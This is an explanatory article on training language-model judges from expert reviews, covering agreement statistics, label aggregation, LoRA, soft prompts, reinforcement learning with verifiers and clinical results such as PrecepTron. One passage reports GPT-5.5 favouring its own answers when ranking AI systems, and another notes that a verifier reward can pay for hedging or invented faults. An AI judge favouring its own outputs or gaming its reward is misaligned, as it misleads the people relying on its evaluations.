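# Fine-tuning language-model judges on expert reviews: what transfers, what overfits, and how to measure it

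## What does it mean to train a judge on expert reviews?

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates work such as an answer to a medical question, a mathematical proof, a translation or a scientific paper. It outputs a score, a ranking, or a decision to accept or reject. Researchers use judges because language models now produce far more text than qualified people have time to read. Grading by physicians, for instance, is slow and expensive, so *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced PrecepTron, a judge trained on physicians' scores. Such training adjusts an existing model so that its verdicts resemble those of professionals, and the model usually agrees with them more often afterwards. The value of that extra agreement depends on what the model learned from them.

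An item is one piece of work that a judge evaluates. A case is the patient, question or problem that an item responds to. One case can have several items, as when five chatbots answer the same question. The generator is the person or model that produced the item. A reviewer is a professional whose evaluation serves as a label, and a dataset's panel is the group of reviewers who labelled it. The base judge is the model before fine-tuning, prompted with the same rubric. A gain means an improvement over the base judge.

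### Scoring one item, or choosing between two

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees a single item and gives it a score or a category, usually with the help of a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached). In pairwise comparison, it sees two items for the same case and picks the better one. The input is x = (Q, R₁, R₂), a question and two responses, and the output is a verdict, often with a written explanation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found pointwise scoring in 42 of 49 healthcare studies and pairwise comparison in only seven. Pairwise comparison is more common outside medicine, and *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls it the dominant format.

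Scoring n items pointwise takes n judgements, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, or 4,950 for 100 items. Pairwise judges also tend to favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so careful researchers run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. Pointwise judges avoid both problems but need a stable scale, on which a 3 always means the same thing. Some tasks require pointwise scores. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, concerns the grading of students' mathematical solutions against a reference answer, with partial credit for partly valid work, and a student gains little from learning only that someone else's proof was better.

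### The forms that expert reviews take

Scores are the simplest expert data. For example, a physician reads an answer and awards it 14 of 19 rubric points. Preferences compare two answers, and can also record how much better one is than the other. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 practising physicians compared pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with separate ratings for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Reviewers produce a ranking when they compare more than two items, and researchers can also build one by combining many pairwise choices.

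Reviewers also write comments, which explain their scores. Two physicians may both give an answer 3 out of 5, one because it contains a wrong dose and the other because it rambles. Edits are the least direct form of review. A translator's corrections to a draft show where the faults were and what a better version looks like, and a developer can turn them into a preference for the corrected text over the original. Edits take some interpretation, because a change may fix an error or only reflect the editor's taste in style.

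### Supervised fine-tuning

The commonest way to train on such data is supervised fine-tuning. A developer turns each review into a pair of texts. The input x holds the instructions, the rubric, the case and the item; the target y holds what the reviewer decided, for instance "Score: 3", perhaps followed by the comment. A language model works by assigning probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer can compute how probable the model finds the reviewer's verdict. Training then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the loss

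L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎),

where θ stands for the weights, yₜ is the t-th token of the target and y₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. Suppose the physician gave a 3 and the model puts a probability of 0.2 on "3". That token contributes a loss of 1.61. If training lifts the probability to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.36. The same small correction, over hundreds or thousands of reviews, produces the fine-tuned judge.

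Only the label enters this formula, so training pushes the model toward 3 even if the physician was tired and the answer deserved a 4.

Most studies still don't fine-tune the judge, at least in medicine. Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 11 did. More changed the prompt, by rewording the instructions or adding examples.

### Copying a stronger model

The labels can also come from a larger language model, as they did for many early fine-tuned judges. The standard example is *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023). The researchers collected 105,000 questions, drew answers from 11 open models and paired the answers at random. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored both answers in each pair and gave reasons. The researchers fine-tuned models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of these judgements. To counter bias toward an answer's position, they added copies of training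 pairs with the two answers swapped. In a test, this led the smallest model to give the same verdict after a swap 79% of the time, up from 73%, while its agreement with GPT-4 barely changed.

The GPT-4 judgements were attractive because they were cheap, at about $4,000 for 100,000 comparisons, or four cents each. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues took a median of 127 seconds per submission, and at that pace the same number of comparisons would take them roughly 3,500 hours.

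The largest JudgeLM model matched GPT-4's verdict on 89% of validation pairs. On a separate test set with human labels, from an earlier judge called PandaLM, its agreement was 75%. The 89% measures how well the model reproduces GPT-4's verdicts, while the 75% measures its agreement with people. The two sets contain different items, so the gap reflects a change of material as well as a change of labeller. Zhu and colleagues liken their method to knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. They also compare agreement of about 90% with GPT-4 to the 82% agreement between people on another benchmark. This comparison is loose, because a single teacher is probably easier to match than a group of people.

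A student can outdo its teacher. GPT-4 scored only 66% on the PandaLM labels, nine points below the model trained on its judgements. But a student has no obvious way to acquire professional knowledge that is missing from the teacher's judgements. If GPT-4 cannot tell sound dietary advice from a fad, its judgements will not contain that distinction, even if there are 100,000 of them.

### Why people turned to experts

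The prompted judges of 2023 seemed to work well on everyday conversation. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an early finding that GPT-4 and people agreed 85% of the time on which chatbot reply was better. It was unclear whether this would hold in specialised work, and a study of dietitians and psychologists gave one of the first direct answers.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. They wrote 25 prompts a client might type for each field, on topics such as food allergies and diabetes for the dietitians and anxiety and bipolar disorder for the psychologists. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered every prompt. The experts saw the two answers in random order, chose the better one overall, answered two narrower questions, such as which was more accurate or clearer,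 and briefly explained each choice. GPT-4 did the same task as a judge, prompted but not fine-tuned.

| Agreement on the better answer overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with the judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with the judge, prompted to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay users with the judge | 80% | 80% |

Agreeing with an expert 60% of the time is not much better than the 50% expected by chance. But the experts agreed with each other only 72 to 75% of the time, so the fair comparison is with that range, and the judge fell 11 or 12 points short. Telling GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or a psychologist closed four points of that gap.

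Szymanski and colleagues also recruited ten lay users for each field, and the judge agreed with them far more often than with the experts. The researchers attribute this to developers tuning general models largely on the preferences of ordinary users, whose standards a judge made from such a model inherits. The written reasons fit this explanation. GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts wanted short and plain answers. It also passed over content that the experts considered harmful, such as an answer that told the reader what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The study is small, with 25 prompts per field and a single pair of generators, and the judge is long out of date. For further work, the researchers suggested fine-tuning judges on experts' choices and explanations.

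Better models alone have not closed the gap. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same comparisons as their 149 physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which of four AI systems was best, but ordered the rest differently. The average rank correlation with the physicians (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse) was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. These numbers are rough, because with only four systems to rank, one swapped pair changes tau by 0.33. The results also warrant caution because OpenEvidence, whose tool the physicians rated best, supplied the main set of questions and sent out the surveys. Prompted judges do better in the wider literature. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, finds moderate to strong alignment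 with experts in many settings, though it varies a good deal with the task, the rubric and the model.

### Measuring agreement

All the percentages so far are percent agreement, the share of items on which two parties give the same verdict. It is easy to grasp and easy to inflate. Suppose a reviewer and a judge each accept or reject 100 answers, most of which are fine:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
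|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Reviewer rejects | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The judge and the reviewer agree on 90 answers out of 100, but the judge accepted all five answers that the reviewer rejected and rejected five that the reviewer accepted. A judge that accepted every answer would agree with the reviewer on 95.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that would arise if both parties kept their overall rates of acceptance but handed out verdicts at random:

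κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here both accept 95% of the time, so p_e = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095 ≈ −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0. If the 100 answers had been split evenly, with 45 joint acceptances, 45 joint rejections and 10 disagreements, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

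The table comes from Shankar and Bangdiwala's *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014). They treat the low value as a defect of kappa and prefer their own statistic, which puts the agreement at 0.895. For a judge whose job is to find bad answers, the low kappa is the more useful warning. Their objection is reasonable when someone compares kappas across datasets, because kappa depends on how common bad answers are as well as on how well the judge spots them.

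Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equal, which suits accept-or-reject decisions. On a five-point scale it makes little sense to count a 4 against a 5 as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa therefore charges each disagreement by the square of its distance, so that a miss of four points costs sixteen times as much as a miss of one. In symbols,

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)²,

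where O_ij is the share of items that got score i from one party and j from the other, and E_ij is the share that chance would produce. Even this forgiving version can look bleak beside a percentage. The physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues agreed with one another 74 to 77% of the time, but their quadratic-weighted kappa lay between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the dimensions and was 0.09 on verifiability.

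Kappa handles two raters. Panels are often larger, and not every reviewer sees every item, so many datasets report Krippendorff's alpha instead, which copes with any number of reviewers and with missing scores. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same item and D_e is the disagreement to expect if scores had nothing to do with items. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement: 0 or 1 for categories, a difference in rank for ordered grades, a squared difference for numerical scores. By a common convention an alpha of 0.80 or more counts as reliable, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports tentative conclusions only.

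Alpha and kappa also treat leniency differently. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement uses each rater's own acceptance rate, which partly offsets disagreement caused by one rater being more generous, whereas alpha's estimate uses everyone's pooled scores. For example, two pairs of reviewers might each agree on 60 of 100 items, with the reviewers in the first pair accepting 60 and 70 items and those in the second accepting 60 and 30. Kappa is 0.13 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second, even though the second pair differs more in strictness. Alpha rises less, from 0.13 to 0.20.

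### What a rise in agreement can mean

If a fine-tuned judge agrees with its panel more often than the base judge did, it may have learned the shared signal, the part of a score on which qualified reviewers in general would agree. For example, it may have learned to mark down an answer for missing a dangerous drug interaction, which almost any physician would endorse.

The judge may instead have learned the panel's idiosyncrasies, stable habits that other qualified reviewers do not share. It is hard to tell from one panel which habits these are. The psychologists who worked with Szymanski and colleagues disliked long answers, reasoning that too much information can overwhelm an anxious client. A judge trained on their choices would learn this preference whether it is shared across their profession or particular to those ten people.

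Or the judge may have memorised, doing well on the training items and similar ones without learning a rule that works on new items. Something similar can happen without any change to the weights. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes repeatedly rewording a judge's prompt until its verdicts fitted 540 items that the researchers had labelled by hand. With the final prompt, the DeepSeek model used for the tuning reached a weighted kappa of 0.56 on those items and 0.35 on 108 fresh ones. Another model, Kimi K3, scored 0.71 on both. Fresh items exposed the problem there, but if a judge has learned a panel's idiosyncrasy, fresh items labelled by the same panel cannot expose it, because the new labels contain it too.

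## How are expert reviews turned into a trained judge?

Supervised fine-tuning needs one target score for each item, but reviewers often disagree, so the developer must decide which score counts as the right answer. This decision can build some of the panel's habits into the judge before training begins. The developer must then choose a training method, and each method carries some risk of overfitting, which means fitting the training reviews in ways that don't help with new items or other reviewers.

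### One reviewer, an average or a reconciled score

Suppose three physicians give the same answer 2, 3 and 5 out of 5. A simple model of such scores is

yᵢⱼ = sᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where yᵢⱼ is the score that reviewer j gives to item i, sᵢ is the shared signal, bⱼ is the reviewer's leniency, and eᵢⱼ is everything else, such as tiredness or a misread sentence.

A judge trained on one physician's scores learns that physician's leniency, bⱼ, in full because it is the same for every item. The errors vary from item to item and tend to cancel over a large dataset. Averaging three physicians' scores reduces both the leniency and the errors. If the physicians' leniencies are independent, the variance of their mean leniency is a third of the variance for one physician. But averaging cannot remove a habit that all three share, perhaps because they trained at the same hospital. It also hides disagreement,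 since scores of 3, 3 and 3 produce the same target as 1, 3 and 5.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained on the rounded mean of three annotators' scores, which would turn 2, 3 and 5 into a 3. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, used the median on the datasets that recorded individual scores, and discarded items whose scores had a standard deviation above 1. That rule would discard an item scored 2, 3 and 5, and it removed about two thirds of the translations in one dataset, leaving 6,934 of 19,950. They used the remaining items for testing as well as training, so their results describe agreement on translations that the translators scored similarly.

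Reviewers can also discuss an item and agree on a single score. Discussion can correct a mistake that averaging would only dilute. For example, if one physician overlooked a wrong dose, a colleague can point it out. But discussion may also favour the most senior or most stubborn reviewer, and readers can't detect this from the final score.

Buckley and colleagues trained PrecepTron on the reconciled score where there was one, and otherwise on the score of one physician picked at random. Picking at random preserves some of the disagreement between physicians. If similar answers get a 2, a 3 and a 5 equally often, the next-token loss is lowest when the model puts a probability of one third on each. For answers without a reconciled score, the researchers tested the judge against the physicians' mean score, a different kind of target from the one used in training. None of these three studies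 reports training the same judge on two kinds of target, so it is unknown how much the choice matters.

### The score as a token

Buckley et al. and Janusko et al. both excluded the prompt from the next-token loss, so the model was not trained to reproduce the rubric, the case or the item. The model can still memorise which score goes with a case it has seen.

The loss also treats scores as unrelated words. Suppose the physician gave a 1. One model puts a probability of 0.4 on "1" and 0.6 on "2", while another puts 0.4 on "1" and 0.6 on "5". Both incur a loss of 0.92, although the second is much further off. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, address this with the expected score

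ŷ = Σₖ k · p(k | x),

where k runs over the possible scores, and with the squared error (ŷ − y)². The first model's expected score is 1.6, for an error of 0.36. The second's is 3.4, for an error of 5.76. Squared error has a blind spot of its own, because it cannot tell a confident 3 from an even split between 1 and 5. The full TRACT method also keeps the next-token loss, but for another reason: it teaches the model to write out its reasoning before it gives a score.

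The difference showed up mostly on unfamiliar material, so a developer who used only the test set that came with the training data would have missed most of it. Chiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 100,000 scored responses without written reasoning, once with next-token loss and once with squared-error loss. They measured Pearson's r, a correlation that is 1 for a perfect straight-line relation and 0 for none. On the test set that came with the training data, the next-token judge reached 0.89 and the squared-error judge 0.93. On MT Bench, a set of conversations from another source, they reached 0.28 and 0.48.

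The squared-error judge also output its expected score instead of its most likely one, but this probably explains little of the gain. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made only that change on three models, and the average correlation rose by less than 0.02 for each. A larger concern is that GPT-4 supplied the training scores in both studies. Training on physicians' scores could plausibly bring the same benefit, but neither study measures it.

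When most reviewers' scores are high, scoring everything high is another shortcut for lowering the judge's loss. Buckley and colleagues therefore repeated training items with rarer scores.

### LoRA

Retraining every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices that multiply the vectors passing through it. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, low-rank adaptation uses

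W = W₀ + (α/r) B A.

B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix. The rank r is much smaller than d and k, and the constant α sets the size of the correction. Training changes only A and B. Since B starts at zero, the judge is identical to the base judge before training.

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many, but the correction can respond to at most 16 independent directions in its input. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a model to a new task needs only a few such directions. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, they found a rank of one or two could be enough. In one configuration, the trained part took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model.

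LoRA's small files are useful for judges because one base model can serve many rubrics, with a separate set of matrices for each. Buckley and colleagues trained each rubric's matrices on a single graphics processor, with rank 16 and α = 32. They suggest that researchers could also swap matrices to replace one panel's preferences with another's, for instance generalists' with specialists'.

Buckley and colleagues hypothesise that LoRA's low rank and a small number of passes over the data protect against overfitting by limiting how far the weights can move. They trained judges for one pass and for three, with three runs of each. Average agreement on held-out cases was two to six percentage points higher after three passes on all five tasks, while weighted kappa changed by 0.03 or less, so three passes were evidently not too many. They did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so LoRA's effect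 on overfitting remains a conjecture.

LoRA's low rank may not prevent overfitting. For one of the rubrics, PrecepTron had 93 scored responses to learn from, and its LoRA matrices corrected seven weight matrices in every layer of the model, which gave it ample capacity to memorise the scores. Low rank also seems to do little to stop a judge from learning its reviewers' idiosyncrasies, because a small correction should be able to express simple rules such as adding half a point to everything or marking down long answers. Testing on the held-out cases could not detect such habits, because the same panels had scored those cases.

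### Soft prompt tuning

Soft prompt tuning changes even less. A language model first converts each token of its input into a vector, called an embedding. In soft prompt tuning, the developer places m extra vectors in front of these, so that the model receives

(p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ),

where e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of the rubric, case and item. The extra vectors need not correspond to any words. They start as random numbers, or as copies of the embeddings of a short instruction, and training adjusts them to reduce

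L(P) = − Σₜ log p_θ,P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎).

This is the ordinary next-token loss, except that training updates only the extra vectors P and keeps the model's weights θ fixed. Janusko and colleagues used 32 vectors. In a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, that is 131,072 trainable numbers, as many as in a rank-16 LoRA update to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

The researchers trained a separate soft prompt for each combination of four models and three qualities of a shopping chatbot's replies: bias, toxicity and personalisation. Agreement with the annotators rose in all twelve combinations. To check that the training caused the improvement, they also tried putting 32 random, untrained vectors in front of the input. The trained vectors did better in nearly every condition, but random ones sometimes improved on a very poor base judge, apparently because disturbing the input can stop a model from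 giving almost everything the same score.

A soft prompt has so few trainable numbers that it has less capacity than LoRA to memorise individual items. It may also memorise less in practice, but this is a guess because Janusko and colleagues did not compare the two methods. Learning where a panel draws the line between a 3 and a 4 takes much less capacity than memorising items, and soft prompts may be especially good at it. One of the base judges had partly reversed the toxicity scale, so some of its later gain probably came from correcting the direction. The researchers think the vectors encode a mixture of the task, the use of the scale and the annotators' policy, and say their experiments cannot separate these.

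### Training on reasons as well as scores

A bare score gives the model little to learn from. If a reviewer also explained the score, the developer can train the model to produce the explanation t and then the score y from the input x, with the loss −log p(t, y | x). The trained judge writes an explanation before each score. However, explanations are expensive to collect, and most datasets lack them.

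Developers can have a stronger model write the explanations, but a judge trained on another model's reasoning must later work from its own. To reduce this mismatch, Chiang and colleagues first trained a model on explanations by GPT-4, then had it write new ones, paired these with the original scores and trained the starting model again on the pairs. Without this second round, the average correlation was 0.094 lower. Oddly, the method discards the score that each new explanation led to, so an explanation that supports a score of 2 may be paired with a 4.

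*Through the Judge's Eyes* avoids this by filtering the model's reasoning against human scores. Zhang, Gao and colleagues started from human scores with no explanations. For each item, they gave a reasoning model the reviewers' rubric and had it reason to a score 16 times. They kept the first attempt whose score matched the human one and treated its reasoning as a stand-in for the reviewer's. They then used LoRA to train a separate 8-billion-parameter judge for each task on the reasoning and the score. The table gives Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the human ones.

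| Task, and who scored it | Base judge | Trained on scores only | Trained on reasoning and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (expert graders) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Translation (professional translators) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Summaries, consistency (expert annotators) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Summaries, fluency (expert annotators) | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Stories, complexity (crowd workers) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
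| Stories, engagement (crowd workers) | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Chatbot replies, correctness (trained raters) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chatbot replies, helpfulness (trained raters) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

Reasoning helped on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth, rating how engaging a story is, the judge lost nearly all its agreement with the raters. That task may be the most subjective of the eight, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues suspect a shortage of good data. The averages also understate the value of training on scores alone, which produced a good part of the gain on three of the four tasks with expert labels. Some of the difference between the columns may come from how the judges were set up. The scores-only judge was a single model trained on all the tasks together, while each judge in the last column specialised in one. The scores-only judge also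 had to answer without reasoning, although its base model normally reasons first.

The selected reasoning probably doesn't resemble what the reviewers were thinking. Even a model that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would match the human score at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time. Real models don't guess at random, but a match is still weak evidence, and the researchers say that it guarantees nothing. If a score reflects a reviewer's quirk, the filter will keep any plausible argument that leads to that score, and the judge will learn the quirk along with a justification the reviewer never gave.

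The filter also drops any item that all 16 attempts miss. Some of these items will have careless scores, and losing them does no harm. Others may depend on knowledge that the reviewer had and the model lacked, and those are the most valuable examples in the set. The study does not separate the two. To limit memorisation, the researchers used early stopping, a standard safeguard. They tracked agreement on separate validation items and kept the version of the judge with the highest agreement.

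The inferred reasoning is useful even without fine-tuning. Zhang, Gao and colleagues used a language model to distil it into clearer instructions and rubrics, which they gave to four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The average tau rose from 0.316 with the original rubric to 0.361. Even with the original rubric, the larger models agreed with people more closely than the fine-tuned small model did.

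### Reinforcement learning from expert scores

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given text. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own analysis and score, and a formula computes a reward by comparing that score with the expert's. The developer therefore needs only the expert's score, not a written analysis. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model judge the same item several times, then makes the analyses with above-average rewards for that group more likely and the others less likely.

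*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on human verdicts about whether proofs were correct. The model's accuracy on 292 proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, but the researchers warn that this result may be inflated because the training and test proofs came from the same distribution.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, took the method further. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a language model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The researchers then trained a judge, which they call a verifier, to list a proof's faults and give it a score. Its reward was

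R = R_format · R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the mathematician's. R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 1 earns half the reward. This is kinder to near misses than a reward for exact matches, but it also pays for hedging, since a verifier that answered 0.5 every time would never earn less than half.

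A more serious problem is that the formula can reward a verifier whose reasons are wrong. Suppose a mathematician gives a proof 0 because its fourth step assumes what the proof sets out to show. A verifier that misses this flaw, reports a nonexistent error in the second step and also gives 0 earns the full reward. This matters in practice because Shao and colleagues wanted a model that could use such lists of errors to repair its own proofs.

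They therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. With these scores they trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, and added its rating to the reward:

R = R_format · R_score · R_meta.

Because the new reward multiplies its terms, a correct score supported by an invented fault can receive zero reward. After training with this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so measuring only score agreement would have missed the improvement.

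The 0.96 should be read cautiously because it comes from the meta-verifier, the same model whose scores the verifier was trained to raise. The rise could partly reflect analyses whose flaws the meta-verifier misses. An independent check by mathematicians would show how much of the rise is real, but Shao and colleagues report none for this figure.

In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with automatic ones. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it found. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, that score became the label. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got a 1. The remaining proofs could be discarded or sent to experts. Shao and colleagues state that the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgement but give no figure. Automatic labels avoid the errors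 people make on off days, but they can carry the verifier's mistakes into its next round of training. For example, a strict or lenient view of what counts as an omitted detail, learned from the first mathematicians, could persist.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar reward, in which a meta-verifier compares the judge's analysis with the expert's. After training, the judge reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof correct every time. If the judge misses a subtle flaw 70% of the time and the readings are independent, it will miss the flaw in all eight only about 6% of the time. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the judge will reject about a third of correct proofs. The complete system scored 82.1 on a version of F1, a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms, and clearly beat a prompted GPT-5.5. This score reflects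 the combined effect of the reward and the repeated readings.

Whether reinforcement learning overfits less than supervised training is partly a measured question. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter judge already trained with the TRACT method and continued with two kinds of reward. One paid only for exactly the right score. The other used the probabilities the judge assigned to every score:

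r = −(ŷ − y)² + λ log p(y | x, c),

where ŷ is again the expected score, c is the judge's reasoning and λ is a weight. The table gives Pearson's r.

| Training | Test set closest to the training data | Average of three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (TRACT) | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Then reinforcement learning, exact match | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Then reinforcement learning, expected score | 0.93 | 0.60 |

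The last judge did slightly worse on familiar material and better on the rest, as one would expect if it overfit less. Extra training alone cannot explain this, because the exact-match judge also had extra training. A reward based on the distance between the printed score and the target did no better than exact matching. The average correlation over all four test sets was 0.634 for the distance reward, 0.641 for exact matching and 0.679 for the expected-score reward. This is a slight reason for caution about rewarding verifiers with 1 − |s′ − s|, although the models and tasks are very different. These experiments also relied on training scores from GPT-4, so they show how well a judge handles unfamiliar items but not whether reinforcement learning makes it less likely to copy a human panel's habits.

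## How much does fine-tuning improve a judge, and compared with what?

The measured gain from fine-tuning depends on the comparison. A fine-tuned judge usually beats the same model before fine-tuning, but a hospital with a few hundred physician scores has other options. It could prompt a larger model, put some of the scores into the prompt as examples, or use them to correct the original judge's scale. Fine-tuning adds little if one of these works as well.

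### PrecepTron

To train PrecepTron, Buckley and colleagues pooled 9,217 physician scores, mostly from seven earlier studies. Eleven physicians gave the scores, and 160 clinicians and nine AI models wrote the answers they scored. The researchers tested the judge on five tasks. Two involve lists of possible diagnoses, one for difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and one for emergency-room patients at a Boston hospital. Both use the Bond scale, whose possible scores are 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 for a list that contains the correct diagnosis. The other tasks are diagnostic reasoning (19 points), decisions about managing a patient, and consultation notes (10 points).

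The base judge was Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Buckley and colleagues trained it on a fifth of the cases in each task, or on two cases where a task had fewer than ten, and tested on the rest. Each task had between 2 and 46 training cases. Each cell below gives accuracy, then quadratic-weighted kappa.

| Task | Base judge | PrecepTron | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physicians with one another |
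|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM diagnoses | 82%, 0.55 | 92%, 0.71 | 87%, 0.65 | 74%, 0.56 | 83%, 0.62 | 92%, 0.68 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 46%, 0.62 | 61%, 0.80 | 30%, 0.54 | 28%, 0.48 | 68%, 0.80 | 67%, 0.92 |
| Patient management | 72%, 0.75 | 80%, 0.78 | 71%, 0.86 | 84%, 0.88 | 80%, 0.88 | 95%, 0.90 |
| Consultation notes | 76%, 0.54 | 81%, 0.80 | 75%, 0.58 | 82%, 0.81 | 78%, 0.71 | 77%, 0.83 |
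| Emergency-room diagnoses | 87%, 0.68 | 91%, 0.60 | 87%, 0.72 | 91%, 0.77 | 86%, 0.73 | 88%, 0.66 |

Accuracy rose by 4 to 15 points on all five tasks, and on three of them it matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other. The biggest gain, on diagnostic reasoning, came from training on only two cases.

The accuracy measure is lenient, though. On the Bond scale, a judge counts as right if its score is within one point of the physicians' score, and on the other tasks if it is within 10% of the maximum. Physicians gave the NEJM answers 88% of the available points on average. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would count as right whenever the physicians gave a 3, a 4 or a 5, which is probably most of the time.

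Kappa is a stricter measure than accuracy. On diagnostic reasoning, PrecepTron's accuracy is only six points below the physicians', but its kappa is 0.80 against their 0.92. The physicians' figures are also slightly easier to match than they should be, because they measure agreement between individual physicians, while the judge is compared with a reconciled or average score, which contains less noise.

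On the emergency room task, accuracy rose from 87% to 91% while kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. Buckley and colleagues call the decline modest and do not explain it. One possible cause is fewer but larger errors, since quadratic weighting penalizes large errors most. Bad luck in training is an unlikely cause. Buckley and colleagues tried four versions of the training recipe, with three runs of each, and the average kappa on this task was between 0.62 and 0.64 for each version.

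### What the ablations show

Buckley and colleagues used balanced resampling to keep the judge from giving high marks to everything. They sorted the training answers into low-, middle- and high-scoring groups, then repeated answers in the smaller groups until each group matched the largest or reached five times its original size.

Without resampling, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%. The judge had drifted toward the most common scores, which the tolerant accuracy measure barely penalized. On the other four tasks, resampling changed kappa by 0.02 or less. Accuracy was higher without it on three of those four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might well have dropped resampling, despite its benefit on the consultation notes.

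The 0.72 is an average over three training runs. The released judge, shown in the table, scored 0.80 on the same task, so it seems to have come from a good run. Averaging also removes nearly all of the gain in kappa on patient management, where the three runs averaged 0.76 and the base judge scored 0.75.

The 185 test answers on diagnostic reasoning concern only four cases, and the test answers on patient management concern only three. Buckley and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling answers (or each respondent's total for a case), which treats the 40-odd answers to one case as independent. The intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty about performance on new cases.

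Some of the gain may also come from formatting. When a judge failed to return a readable score, the researchers filled in the score farthest from the physicians'. This penalty is sensible, but if the base judge failed more often than PrecepTron, part of the improvement came from returning readable scores more often.

If physicians tend to give AI-written answers higher marks, a judge could also learn to agree with them by rewarding AI prose style. To test for this, Buckley and colleagues removed the answers by GPT-4 and o1 from the diagnostic-reasoning training set, retrained the judge and compared its scores on held-out answers with those of the standard version. They found no sign that the judge had learned to reward the style. This is reassuring for that task, but the test would not detect a bias toward AI prose that the base model already had.

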